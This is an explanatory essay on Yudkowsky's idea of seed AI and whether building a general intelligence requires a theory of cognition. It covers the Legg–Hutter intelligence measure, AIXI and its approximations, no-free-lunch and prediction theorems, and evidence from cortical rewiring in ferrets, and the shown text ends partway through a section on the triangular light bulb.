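# Seed AI and whether building a general intelligence requires a theory of cognition

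## What is a seed AI, and what is meant by a theory of cognition?

A seed AI is a program that people design to become generally intelligent by improving itself. It starts out weak, works on its own design, gets somewhat better at that work, and uses the gain to make further gains, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and for many years a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), coined the term "seed AI". He thought no single principle of intelligence would be enough to build one, and that the designers would need a theory of cognition, meaning an account of the processes that make up a mind, what each of them does and how they work together. That view has since become harder to defend, because companies now train very capable AI systems without first working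 out such an account.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November, described himself as the inventor of the term and defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that greater intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to invent nanotechnology. The definition on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with close ties to Yudkowsky, doesn't require the AI to understand its code. It describes a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the broad sense is an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work people can do, that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its source code "without human intervention". That last condition is stricter than Yudkowsky's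 own account, since Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, expected programmers to help at first by supplying clear measures of success while the young AI improved small parts of itself.

A seed AI differs from a program that its makers intend to be at human level when they first switch it on. An earlier version of the LessWrong wiki page drew this contrast and gave as examples of such programs Cyc, a vast store of common-sense knowledge that people at the company Cycorp entered by hand, and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Watson is a poor example, since IBM built it to win a television quiz, but it still illustrates the difference, because people improve both programs by editing them, whereas a seed AI edits itself. Ordinary learning does not count as this kind of editing, because a person who studies mathematics gains knowledge without rebuilding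 the machinery with which she learns.

Yudkowsky expected the first working version of a seed AI to be "a complete but imbecilic mind", with all the main subsystems already working together in crude form. Its builders could make these parts badly, but they could not leave any of them out. He thought human evolution had produced very complex brains first and general intelligence last, whereas an AI project would get generality first and most of the complexity afterwards. He also denied that self-improvement would let builders avoid the hard part, because it achieves nothing until the system has some intelligence to apply. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, another mailing-list message, guessed that building a seed AI would be 80% building general intelligence, 10% making it improve itself and 10% making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that benefits people and does not harm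 them.

### From Good's machine to "Levels of Organization"

The idea of machines designing better machines is older than the term "seed AI". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His process starts with a machine that surpasses the ablest person. Yudkowsky wanted to start far below that level, with a program that could at first improve only small pieces of itself, which made it urgent to work out what that first program should contain.

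Yudkowsky developed the proposal in three texts. He announced the first, "Coding a Transhuman AI", on 18 May 2000 in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), declaring that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The text ran to 180 kilobytes, and its version number suggests an earlier draft. He split it in two exactly a year later, according to the version history at the end of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). One half became "General Intelligence and Seed AI", which contained the theory of how to build the AI. The other became *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to give it good goals, which he launched as version 1.0 on 15 June 2001.

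In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised anyone planning for safety to assume that a self-modifying system could begin an open-ended build-up of complexity without having general intelligence. This seems to contradict what he wrote a year later, but it is weak evidence that he expected this to happen, because he offered the assumption as a safety margin, much as a bridge engineer assumes that most of the traffic will be fifteen-ton trucks.

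The third text, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", has a 2002 copyright date and was to appear in a book with the working title *Real AI*. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), and the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2007) is on pages 389 to 501. The chapter is usually cited as 2007, but its arguments date from 2002, before anyone had trained a large language model. The editors' sense of AGI also differs from the broad one. Goertzel and Pennachin meant, loosely, a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve problems that nobody knew about when it was made. They avoided the term "human-level" because they doubted that it has a clear meaning for a machine quite unlike a person.

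### Two kinds of theory

A general theory of intelligence states what intelligence is, or what ideally intelligent behaviour would be, for every possible agent, without describing the agent's parts. For example, "An intelligent agent chooses the action with the best expected result, given its evidence" applies equally well to a person, a robot or an alien. A theory of cognition must describe the processes inside the agent, such as one that stores experiences and another that sorts them into kinds, and explain how each one works and what it passes to the others.

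Yudkowsky observed that a bicycle consists of atoms, which physics describes very well, but a person who knows only this does not know which atoms to use or where to put them. He used the comparison to criticize a style of explanation that he thought had misled AI researchers. We know from the mathematics of computation that an AI will come down to ones and zeroes, and from biology that neurons implement human intelligence. But many things that nobody would call generally intelligent also run on ones and zeroes or on neurons. He remarked that a neural network said to share "the same parallel architecture" with the brain shares it at most with an earthworm's brain.

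The comparison is about what a thing consists of, so it has to be stretched to also cover a general theory of intelligence, which is about what a thing achieves, but the stretch seems fair. "A good vehicle carries its rider far for little effort" is a correct standard for judging bicycles, but it doesn't specify a wheel. Later in the paper, Yudkowsky used the bicycle again to describe how a designer closes this second gap, moving from good transport to fast propulsion, then to pushing on the ground, then to a wheel, and finally to spokes and tyres. A theory of cognition would supply the corresponding steps for a mind. Goertzel and Pennachin admired the mathematical definitions of intelligence that Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber contributed to the same volume, but conceded that this work formalises the goal and is not in itself a practical approach to design.

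The terminology varies. In the undated notice *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, Yudkowsky presented his own paper as an attempt at "a general theory of intelligence". By the definitions above, it is a theory of cognition, since nearly all of it concerns parts.

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, described more exactly what is missing when someone knows the atoms and the purpose but not the design. In his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that fully understanding any system that processes information requires explaining it at three levels. A shop till, which is close to Marr's own example, illustrates them. The first level is what the till computes and why. It adds prices, and addition suits the purpose because the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the counter. The second level is the procedure and how the numbers are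 represented. The till might use decimal digits, adding the right-hand column first and carrying the one, or it might do something similar with binary digits. The third level is the hardware, which could be brass wheels, a chip, or a shopkeeper with a pencil. These levels constrain each other only loosely, so a person can know the first and third perfectly and still have no idea of the second.

A general theory of intelligence belongs to Marr's first level, and the fact that brains consist of neurons belongs to his third. A theory of cognition must supply the second. It must also say which separate jobs need doing, because on Yudkowsky's view a mind computes many different things. He had a thought experiment about what happens to people who lack the procedure. Imagine researchers who do not know how addition works inside a computer, and who try to build an adding machine by entering every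 sum of two 32-bit numbers as a separate fact. They would need eighteen billion billion entries. Some of them would blame inadequate computing power. Yudkowsky admitted that the analogy is partly unfair to AI researchers, and it does not prove that they made this mistake, but it gives a good idea of what he feared. (His own "levels of organization", which run from program code up to deliberation, are different from Marr's. They are layers of parts, in the way that cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs.)

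### Three claims in one

Yudkowsky comes closest to stating his thesis at the opening of the 2002 paper, where he denies that intelligence is the complex expression of a simple principle and writes that "intelligence is the complex expression of a complex set of principles." This describes intelligence without mentioning the people who build it. To conclude that builders need a theory, we must also assume that the principles can only get into the machine through someone who knows them, which could well be false.

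It helps, then, to divide the thesis into parts. The division and labels below are this report's, not Yudkowsky's.

- The *knowledge claim*: the builders of a general intelligence must have a theory of cognition before they can build it.
- The *component claim*: a general intelligence must contain certain functions, such as memory and categorisation, whether or not anyone designed them.
- The *explanation claim*: explaining or predicting a mind requires theories of its parts, even if building it does not.

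Human evolution shows that the knowledge claim is false if taken without limits, even if the component claim is true. People remember and categorise, and both abilities may be necessary for general intelligence, but natural selection produced people without using any theory. Yudkowsky himself calls evolution an unintelligent process, so his thesis must apply only to builders who work by design, or at least to builders who lack evolution's enormous amount of time and number of trials. Exactly how far to narrow the thesis is hard to say, because there may be methods between blind selection and deliberate design.

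The opposite combination is also possible. Some early enthusiasts for flight assumed that a flying machine would need to flap its wings like a bird. Airliners don't flap, but their designers still depend on aerodynamics. Similarly, there might be general intelligences that have nothing worth calling memory or categories, which would make the component claim false. But they might all be so hard to find that nobody could build one without understanding the processes it uses. Yudkowsky left some room for this by allowing that an AI might have different senses from ours, provided that it had "a right set".

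Dog breeding shows how the explanation claim differs from the knowledge claim. Breeders produced the greyhound by mating fast dogs, which required no knowledge of physiology. But explaining why a greyhound outruns a bulldog, or predicting how a heart drug will affect its speed, requires an account of hearts, lungs and muscles. Not all predictions require this kind of account. Anyone who can add can predict what a working calculator will display without knowing anything about its circuits. So the explanation claim is most plausible for questions that can't be answered from a system's purpose alone, such as how it will fail.

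Yudkowsky seems to have held all three claims. He makes the component claim when he compares the mind's subsystems to the heart, whose removal stops the body from functioning rather than just making it less efficient. The explanation claim appears in a passage he quotes from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who liken the study of organisms to reverse engineering. The knowledge claim is clearest in a plan of work, *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message of 5 August that set the first two milestones for a seed AI. The parts would first work in isolation, and then all work together to produce "a single choreographed thought", meaning one whose every step the team had worked out beforehand. Working out those steps would require a fairly detailed theory of thinking. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write in everything, though. They would build the machinery that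 forms categories, and the AI would learn concepts such as "butterfly" from experience.

### How engineers train a neural network

Yudkowsky knew about neural networks in 2002 and gave them a minor role. He called them "generically intelligent", meaning that people can train them on any problem where small changes lead steadily to better performance, given enough computing power, but he did not regard that as general intelligence. But the AI systems that now test the knowledge claim are neural networks.

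A neural network is a large collection of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. To train the network, engineers feed in a batch of examples, compare the outputs with the right answers, and express the error as a single number. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates the slope of the error for every weight at once, meaning how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to that slope, and repeats the process with new batches a very large number of times. The engineers choose the arrangement of units, the measure of error and the data, but training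 sets the weights, which hold nearly everything the network has learned.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network first trained to predict what comes next in text. Text is split into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7, and a probability of 1 gives zero. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the result.

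In Marr's terms, the engineers of an LLM know what they trained it to compute, and they know the hardware in detail. Training finds the procedure that connects the two, but does not produce a description of it.

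## Why might a general theory of intelligence not be enough to build one?

The most developed general theory of intelligence comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It defines a score that ranks every possible agent by intelligence and mathematically describes the agent that would score highest. If a general theory were enough to build a general intelligence, this one should be, because it states the goal exactly.

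### A score for every agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed what many psychologists' definitions of intelligence share into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this mathematically. Each round, the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any game, test or problem fits this pattern, and the agent's goal is whatever the environment rewards.

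The score of an agent π, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence and write as Υ, is a sum over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum includes only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, but a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.

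The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. An environment with K = 5 has a weight of 1/32, and one with K = 15 has a weight of 1/32,768, so the same reward adds 1,024 times as much to an agent's score in the first as in the second. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, which partly offsets this difference.

The weighting builds Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, into the definition. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests already assume it. The natural next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial can produce the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

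The ranking looks sensible at the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it plays one complex game superbly and fails everywhere else. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which action followed which observation and what reward resulted, and nearly every environment has some regularity that it can use. Legg and Hutter were less sure where people would rank. They thought that much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses, and wondered whether some learning programs might score about as well as we do.

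They also knew they had left out the mind's parts. They discuss a well-known definition, signed by 52 experts, that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, and agree that an agent lacking any of these would do worse. But they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allow that other capacities, including some that people lack, could have the same effect. The score is therefore a standard for judging a finished agent, and it neither supports nor refutes the component claim.

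### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the fullest short account of AIXI, Hutter's name for the best possible agent. AIXI starts with every possible program as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards those that do not reproduce all its observations so far and weights each survivor by 2 to the power of minus its length. It then calculates how much reward the surviving programs predict for every action and every possible sequence of later events up to some horizon, and takes the action with the highest expected total.

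As a simplified example, suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Button A gives a reward of 1 if the short program is right and nothing otherwise. Button B gives 0.5 if the short program is right and 1 if the long one is. Over one step, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for B, so AIXI presses A. If no reward arrives, only the 12-bit program still fits the history, and AIXI presses B from then on, without having been told what the buttons were for or that it should learn from its mistakes.

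No computer can run the full version of AIXI. Some programs run for an enormously long time before they print anything, and others never print anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, which will happen. AIXI's choices depend on exactly which programs fit its history, so they are uncomputable. A real machine could only approach them by running more programs for longer.

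Even an ideal agent such as AIXI cannot do well in every environment. Hutter gives an example in which the first action leads permanently to either heaven, where every reward is 1, or hell, where every reward is 0, and nothing beforehand indicates which action leads where. No agent can do well in both versions of this world. AIXI is optimal on average over all environments, using the weights described above, which depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable language. But the choice can matter a great deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites proofs that AIXI never comes to act optimally if its starting weights are badly chosen. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a case in which the weights strongly favour worlds where any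 departure from one fixed routine leads to permanently low rewards, so AIXI keeps to the routine and never finds out that it was wrong. Some researchers fix this by making the agent explore more.

### The price of trying everything

Hutter also designed AIXI*tl*, a version that a computer could run in principle. Its builder sets a limit *l* on the length of programs and a limit *t* on how long each may run before acting. The system first searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length and keeps every program within these limits that provably never overstates its expected reward. At each step, it then runs all the programs it kept. Each proposes an action and estimates the expected reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* is at least as intelligent as any program it keeps, by a version of his standard that a computer can apply.

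The time needed for each action is about *t* × 2^*l*. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits. If a computer could try 10^18 of them a second, a single action would take about 40,000 years. Even then, 100 bits is only enough to store about twelve letters of ordinary text. The initial search through proofs would take far longer, since a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. When Hutter first published the theory in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he wanted a system that needed only some constant times as long as its best rival, and he got one with a constant of 2^*l*.

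AIXI*tl* is still a second exception to the knowledge claim, alongside evolution. If any program within its limits is as intelligent as a person, and a short enough proof certifies that program's estimates, AIXI*tl* will match it, even if its builders know nothing about memory, categories or goals. Both AIXI*tl* and evolution avoid the need for a theory by trying a vast number of possibilities. This suggests a more modest claim, that a theory of cognition is needed to make the search practical. Whether anything else could make it practical depends on the methods available, and cannot be determined from the mathematics of AIXI.

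Hutter acknowledged that he seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", but he counted this as progress because the remaining questions are about computation and no longer about what intelligence is. That seems right. Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a precise definition also has a practical use, because without one researchers cannot reliably measure progress towards general intelligence. When they tried to turn the score into a test, they had to work around the same uncomputability.

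### What approximations to AIXI have achieved

The best evidence that the theory can guide builders is an agent built by Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues (*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, 2009). They split AIXI into two jobs, learning to predict the environment and planning what to do, and found a practical substitute for each. For learning, they adapted context tree weighting, a data compression method that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones and favours simpler patterns. For planning, they adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random and focuses mostly on the promising ones instead of examining them all.

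The agent had to learn eight small problems without being told the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 100, and listening loses 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected result of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so the agent has to learn to listen again. The other problems included noughts and crosses, a mouse in a maze and a simplified poker with three cards. With enough experience and enough sampled futures, the agent came close to the best possible play on all eight, and it matched or beat two other general learners.

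This is impressive for a single program that began each task knowing so little about it, but the program learned slowly. The three-card poker took five million rounds of interaction, and noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random took half a million. On the tiger problem, the agent had to sample 25,000 possible futures, which took over ten seconds, to choose each action well. The team also had to supply things that AIXI's equation doesn't specify. For each problem, they set how many recent bits the agent could use, from 32 to 96, and how many steps it looked ahead, from 2 to 12. AIXI doesn't need to be made to explore, but the team made this agent try random actions while it was learning because its short horizon often hid the benefit of exploring.

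The general theory helped Veness and colleagues by specifying which two jobs to approximate and what a perfect solution would look like. It didn't specify how to do either job quickly, and the methods they used came from other research. The division into two jobs may also be less basic than it looks. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a universal agent with no separate model of its environment. AIXI predicts what the environment will do and plans with those predictions, whereas this agent learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of steps. If very general agents can be organised this differently, the definition of the goal is a poor guide to which parts an agent needs.

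Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, that deriving practical algorithms that scale from AIXI "remains elusive". They suggest that the case may be like thermodynamics, because knowing thermodynamics does not immediately enable an engineer to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison fits well, and the first engines were also built without the theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the general theory of heat engines in 1824. Newcomen knew what his boiler, cylinder and piston were each for, which is much closer to a theory of parts than to a general theory.

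The mathematics can also be read more hopefully. Genewein and colleagues cite results suggesting that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and that training a large enough model to reduce the same kind of error that LLM training reduces could in principle approach the universal ideal. If so, the general theory may describe what training moves towards. But these results allow unlimited data and computing power, so they do not establish how good a predictor of a given size will be.

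### Two theorems against simple learners

Two mathematical results seem at first to rule out any simple recipe for general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the better-known one in "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" (1997). Their result covers procedures that search for a good solution by testing candidates one at a time, without repeats. Averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally, all such procedures do equally well, including one that picks candidates at random.

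Suppose there are three closed boxes, each either holding a prize or empty, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. You open two boxes and find a prize in both. Two arrangements fit what you saw, one with a prize in the third box and one without, so the third box is still as likely to be empty as to hold a prize. The same is true whatever you find in the first two boxes. When every arrangement is equally likely, what you have seen doesn't help you predict what you haven't, so no way of learning from experience can be better than another.

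We can learn from experience because our world has patterns. Bread that fed us yesterday usually feeds us today, and nearby points in a picture usually have similar colours. The theorem gives as much weight to a world in which bread randomly turns to poison as to one in which it does not, and it gives almost all its weight to worlds with no pattern. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid the result because they favour simple environments, and under those weights AIXI scores highest. The theorem still supports a more modest conclusion, that a learner can succeed only if it has a built-in bias towards the kinds of pattern its world contains. That bias might be as large as a complete design for a mind, or as small as a preference for simple patterns and an expectation that similar things behave alike.

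Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a program able to learn to predict every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. Such a program reads an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses each symbol before reading it. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. The result holds even with unlimited time, memory and data, so a faster computer would not help.

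For any predictor, the proof constructs a second program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor is wrong every time on the resulting sequence. The second program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to flip the answer, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with up to *n* bits of complexity, this sequence must have more than *n* bits, because the predictor can't learn it. The predictor must therefore have at least about *n* bits of complexity.

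The complexity this result requires need not be machinery for thinking, although Yudkowsky could have welcomed the result as proof that powerful learning needs complex machinery. Legg also showed how to build a predictor that is barely larger than the minimum. It is a short program that contains one very long number, the count of all programs of up to *n* bits that go on producing output forever. The predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits, waits until that many of them have printed enough symbols, and copies one that agrees with the sequence so far. Nearly all the predictor's complexity is in the number. It has no senses, concepts or goals, and a full understanding of human cognition would not help anyone write it.

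The sequences that force predictors to be complex are just as strange. Legg showed that one small fixed predictor can learn any sequence that some program can produce reasonably fast. This allows 2^100 steps for the hundredth symbol, the same 1.3 × 10^30 as before, and no one will ever meet a sequence that needs more. But the small predictor is too slow to be useful, and Legg notes that a similar theorem requiring complex predictors holds when running time counts as part of complexity. So useful prediction may well need a great deal of complexity to be fast enough.

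Even then, the theorem would tell us only that the complexity has to come from somewhere. Programmers might write it in, evolution might accumulate it, or a training procedure might extract it from data and store it in a network's weights. The knowledge claim needs the complexity to pass through the builders' understanding, and nothing in the proof requires that. (The later argument that learning a human-like mind from data is provably intractable is about the cost of finding such a system, which is a different matter.)

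Legg drew a conclusion that goes against the knowledge claim. He proved that, beyond a complexity he put at very roughly 1,000 bits, nobody can prove from a fixed set of mathematical axioms that a particular predictor learns everything up to that level. Such predictors exist, but because nobody can find them by proof, he inferred that work on very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". His result limits guarantees of perfect generality, which no practical AI needs, so it doesn't show that builders will lack a theory. But Legg saw the complexity of powerful learners as a reason to expect experiments to get ahead of theory, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the theory first.

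### Physics envy and the evolved mind

Yudkowsky argues from biology and from the history of AI. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain intelligence as a few equations explain a great range of physical events. In his view, they had taken up one idea after another, such as logical deduction, parallel processing or randomness, and expected each to produce everything the mind does. He complained that this also stopped them from building on each other's work. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM and EURISKO, programs that used rules of thumb to explore mathematics and other subjects. EURISKO could also modify its own rules. Yudkowsky thought the results remarkable, if perhaps a little exaggerated, yet hardly anyone reused the technique, apparently not even Lenat in his next project, Cyc. The field had treated EURISKO as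 a failed theory of intelligence when it could have kept it as a useful tool.

Yudkowsky admitted to a bias against the search for a single essence of intelligence, and his account of AI's history is open to question. By 2002 every kind of AI project had failed to produce general intelligence, including some that combined many parts, so the failure of the single-idea projects proves little on its own. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by reward, read the same history in nearly the opposite way in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Yudkowsky's biological argument is stronger than his historical one.

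The argument rests on the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argued that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles. Selection keeps whatever works at the time and adds to it. The result is often a collection of very different parts that depend on each other, like the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve of an eye. Yudkowsky imagined a population in which a separate gene produces each of these five parts and each gene is present in 20% of individuals. If the genes are independent, the chance of having all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. Selection could hardly favour a complete eye that appears so rarely and whose genes are separated again in the next generation. If each gene were present in 99% of individuals, about 95% would have the whole eye. So a complex organ has to evolve in steps, with each new part spreading only after the parts it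 needs have become common. In the end, nearly every member of the species has the whole organ.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that AI researchers should study what separates any human being from an amoeba. He reasoned that the complex machinery of the mind is the same in almost everyone, so the differences between clever and ordinary people reveal little about it. This is a good corrective to theories of intelligence based on IQ scores. But the eye example illustrates how complex organs evolve if they have many interdependent parts, and we don't know from it whether general intelligence is such an organ. We can see the separate parts of an eye by taking it apart, while the number of separate designs in the mind is still disputed.

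The timing of human evolution also leaves room for doubt. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees some six or seven million years ago, which gave evolution little time to assemble many new mental organs. Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence appeared late because the brain's older machinery did not contain all the necessary parts until then. A critic could reply that much of that machinery was for running, breathing and finding a mate, and that the crucial addition may have been fairly simple.

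### Is the cortex a general-purpose learner?

One would look for that simple addition in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Yudkowsky cited its division into 52 areas on each side as a sign of the mind's complexity. But in "An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function" (1978), the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle emphasised how alike these areas are. Nearly all of the cortex has the same basic layers, with similar cell types in similar vertical groupings. He proposed that every area performs much the same operation, and that an area is visual or auditory mainly because of what it connects to.

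Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested part of this idea by operating on newborn ferrets. They removed the brain areas that nerve fibres from the eye usually reach and cut off the normal input to a relay station for hearing, so the fibres grew into that station instead. The part of the cortex that normally processes sound then received signals from the eye. Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported in "Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex" (2000) that cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and formed a similar though less orderly map. In a companion study, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur trained ferrets rewired on one side to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to lights, not sounds,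 though they saw less sharply than normal ferrets.

A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that similar tissue does not mean a simple design. A computer chip has vast numbers of nearly identical transistors, and its complexity lies in how they connect. The ferrets are a problem for this reply, because much of the visual organisation in their auditory cortex came from the input. Their genes had not specialised that area for sight, but had apparently produced tissue that can organise itself to suit whatever input it receives, which looks much like a general principle.

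The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Yudkowsky's figures for the brain are a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need around 3.7 million billion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genes must therefore contain rules for how the brain grows and learns, and most of the detail must come from chance, growth and experience.

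A limit of 775 megabytes is not very tight, though. If only 1% of the genome described how to build the brain, that would still be nearly eight megabytes, enough for a large program with many specialised parts. The cortex also isn't perfectly uniform. The layer that receives sensory input is thick in visual cortex and almost absent in the area that controls movement. The ferret experiments exchanged one sense for another, so they don't show that the same tissue could take over planning or language. The brain also includes the hippocampus, which helps form memories, the basal ganglia, which help select actions, and the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons. Each has a quite different structure from the cortex and from the others.

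So the biology supports the view that the brain combines one widely used learning mechanism with several other structures that do different jobs. That is more than one principle, but far fewer than 52 areas might suggest. This is moderately good evidence for the component claim, at least for brains like ours. It is weaker evidence for the knowledge claim than Yudkowsky needed, because a builder who found a good general learning mechanism could let experience produce much of the detailed organisation, as it seems to do in the brain.

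Hutter had considered such objections, noting that many AI researchers think intelligence is too complicated to condense into a few formulas. He disagreed in theory, because AIXI is simple and seems to do everything one could ask. But he agreed that in practice builders should supply special-purpose methods from the start to save computing time, and he expected many of these methods to simplify the system's inputs and outputs. Yudkowsky's position on sensory modalities is similar.

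He took the argument from evolution even more seriously. Over its long history, evolution might have stored in our genes the results of calculations that would take too much computing for anyone to repeat, something like the long number in Legg's predictor. Hutter wrote that in that case no one could derive an efficient AI from a simple formal definition, and his theory would be missing the important part. He thought the information could instead be copied from our genes or from the structure of the brain. An engineer could in principle do that without understanding it.

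## What would a complete theory of a mind contain?

Nobody can yet copy a human brain in working detail, so a builder who accepts Yudkowsky's argument needs a list of the mind's parts and an account of how they fit together. Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" proposed a theory of this kind, called "deliberative general intelligence", with five levels, each built out of the one below. Psychologists and computer scientists had been working on their own theories of the whole mind since the 1970s. Some of those theories run as programs, so we can see what their builders have achieved with them.

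### The five levels

The bottom level is code, which corresponds to neurons in people. The other levels run on it, and Yudkowsky wanted it to do little else. He thought the most important skill for an AI developer was "knowing what not to program." Programmers are trained to turn their own thoughts about a problem into instructions, and he feared that this habit would produce programs that solve particular problems instead of a mind that could solve them.

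The choice of hardware can still change how an AI thinks at the highest level. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does within a second takes no more than about 200 steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. The brain might find a relevant memory by comparing the present scene with every stored memory at once. A computer has far fewer processors, but each is far faster, so its designers might prefer to store similar memories at similar addresses and search only there. Such an AI might miss connections that are obvious to a person and make up for it with longer chains of reasoning.

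The second level is the sensory modalities, which turn raw input into layers of features such as edges, textures and movement. The third level is concepts, which are made from the material the modalities supply. A mind notices what red things have in common and stores it as a pattern, which it can then use both to recognise red things and to imagine red grass. The fourth level is thoughts. A thought is a temporary structure of concepts, typically a sentence, that builds or changes a mental image. The top level is deliberation, in which a mind uses a sequence of thoughts to explain, predict, plan or design something.

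Suppose a woman has lost her keys. She formed the concept "key" long ago, from shapes and glints that her visual system had often delivered. When she thinks "I put my keys down beside the bread", she combines old concepts into a thought she may never have again. She deliberates when she retraces her morning until she concludes that the keys are at the bakery.

Yudkowsky matched the three middle levels to what is wired in, what a mind learns and what it invents on the spot. Evolution wired us to detect edges and shading, but we learn to recognise butterflies by seeing some. Somebody who thinks that a butterfly has landed on the bishop's hat invents that thought on the spot. This distinction explains why he wanted programmers, who take evolution's place in an AI, to leave concepts for the AI to learn. If they give it a finished concept, its other subsystems may be unable to alter that concept,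 which will also lack whatever the AI would have learned while forming it.

The match is only rough, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The hippocampus is wired in but is not a sense, and beliefs and memories of events are learned but are not categories. He also warned that the five levels must be the right five, with the right senses and concepts. That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because if a project with five levels fails, a defender can always say that it had the wrong ones.

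### The triangular light bulb

To show how much goes on inside a single thought, Yudkowsky asked his readers to close their eyes and immediately picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a pyramid with smoothed edges, though others might see a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He then tried to reconstruct what had happened in the second or less before the image settled.

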